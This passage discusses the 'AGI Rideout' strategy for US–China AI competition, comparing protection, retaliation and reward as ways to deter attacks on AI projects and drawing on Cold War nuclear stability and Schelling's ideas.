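Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies less on trust. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and would develop ways to counter rapidly changing military threats from a rival's AI. The strategy draws on the changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, and is meant to keep as many choices as possible open to American leaders, however AI develops.

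In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller distinguishes three ways to discourage an attack on an AI project. A state can protect the project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer rewards such as transparency and shared technology to make peace more attractive than attacking. Rideout relies mostly on protection. Threats are less dependable when sabotage is hard to trace, and sharing technology raises the question of what a rival would do with it.

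Resilience would reduce an American president's reasons to strike first. If the country could survive a rival's sudden advance, the president could check an alarming report before acting on it. Resilience would also reduce what China could expect to gain from sabotage. Unlike restraint, it would work even if China never believed an American promise.

But the strategy addresses only the American half of the commitment problem. China might see better-protected American data centres and new American military defences against Chinese AI, and conclude that the United States was preparing to dominate it safely. To remove that fear, China would also need to be able to withstand an American lead. Schelling suggested that the richer of two nuclear rivals might pay to improve the other's warning system. The equivalent for AI would be for the American government to welcome Chinese defences it could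 not overcome, which no American leader has yet proposed.
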